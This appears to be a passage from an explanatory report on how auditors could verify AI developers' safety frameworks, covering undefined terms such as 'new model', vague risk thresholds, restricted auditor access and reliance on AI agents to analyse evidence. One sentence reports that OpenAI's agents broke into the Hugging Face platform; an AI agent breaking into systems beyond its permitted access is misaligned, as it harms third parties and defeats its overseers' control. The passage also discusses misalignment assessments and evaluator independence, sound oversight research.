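Suppose a developer promises in its framework that a senior manager will sign a risk assessment before staff use any new model. The developer gives the auditor 11 signed assessments. The auditor then asks for the computing records, which show that staff used 14 models during the year. Two of the other three are duplicates under different names. The third is a copy saved partway through training, which engineers used for a week to write code. The auditor can't tell whether this breaks the promise, because the framework doesn't define "new model".

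Other checks would run into similar problems.

| What the auditor would check | Possible evidence | What a standard would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Every model had an assessment before use | Computing records, usage logs and signed assessments | When a saved or modified copy counts as a new model |
| Someone with authority accepted the remaining risk | Minutes, release decisions and written objections | How much risk is acceptable, and who can refuse it |
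| Safeguards worked throughout the year | Repeated tests, change records and responses to alerts | How much testing is enough, and how many failures are tolerable |
| Reportable incidents reached the authorities on time | Incident records and dated reports | How to treat near misses and doubtful cases |
| Outside evaluators were independent | Contracts, payments, rejected staff and refused requests | Which ties disqualify an evaluator, and for how long |

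The most important gap is probably the lack of an agreed limit on risk. Every company in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. One manager might call a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of catastrophe "low", while another might reserve the word for one in a million. An auditor can report that both managers followed the procedure, but can't conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable.

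AI auditors also lack a rule for what to do when developers restrict their access. Auditors of listed US companies can't give an opinion if anyone restricts their work, but METR and Transluce describe the restrictions and publish anyway, which is sensible while the alternative is to learn nothing. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should make reports easier to compare. But a legally required audit also needs a minimum level of access, below which the auditor must refuse to give an opinion. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations.

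The volume of evidence is another difficulty. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers investigated, spending six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they considered significantly worse than human researchers', according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Auditors will probably have to do the same, so a standard should state how much of the AI's work a person must check against the original evidence, and whether auditors may use a developer's own model to read the evidence about that developer. Anthropic's August report includes a review by Claude of its misalignment assessment. That review may catch mistakes but can hardly count as independent.
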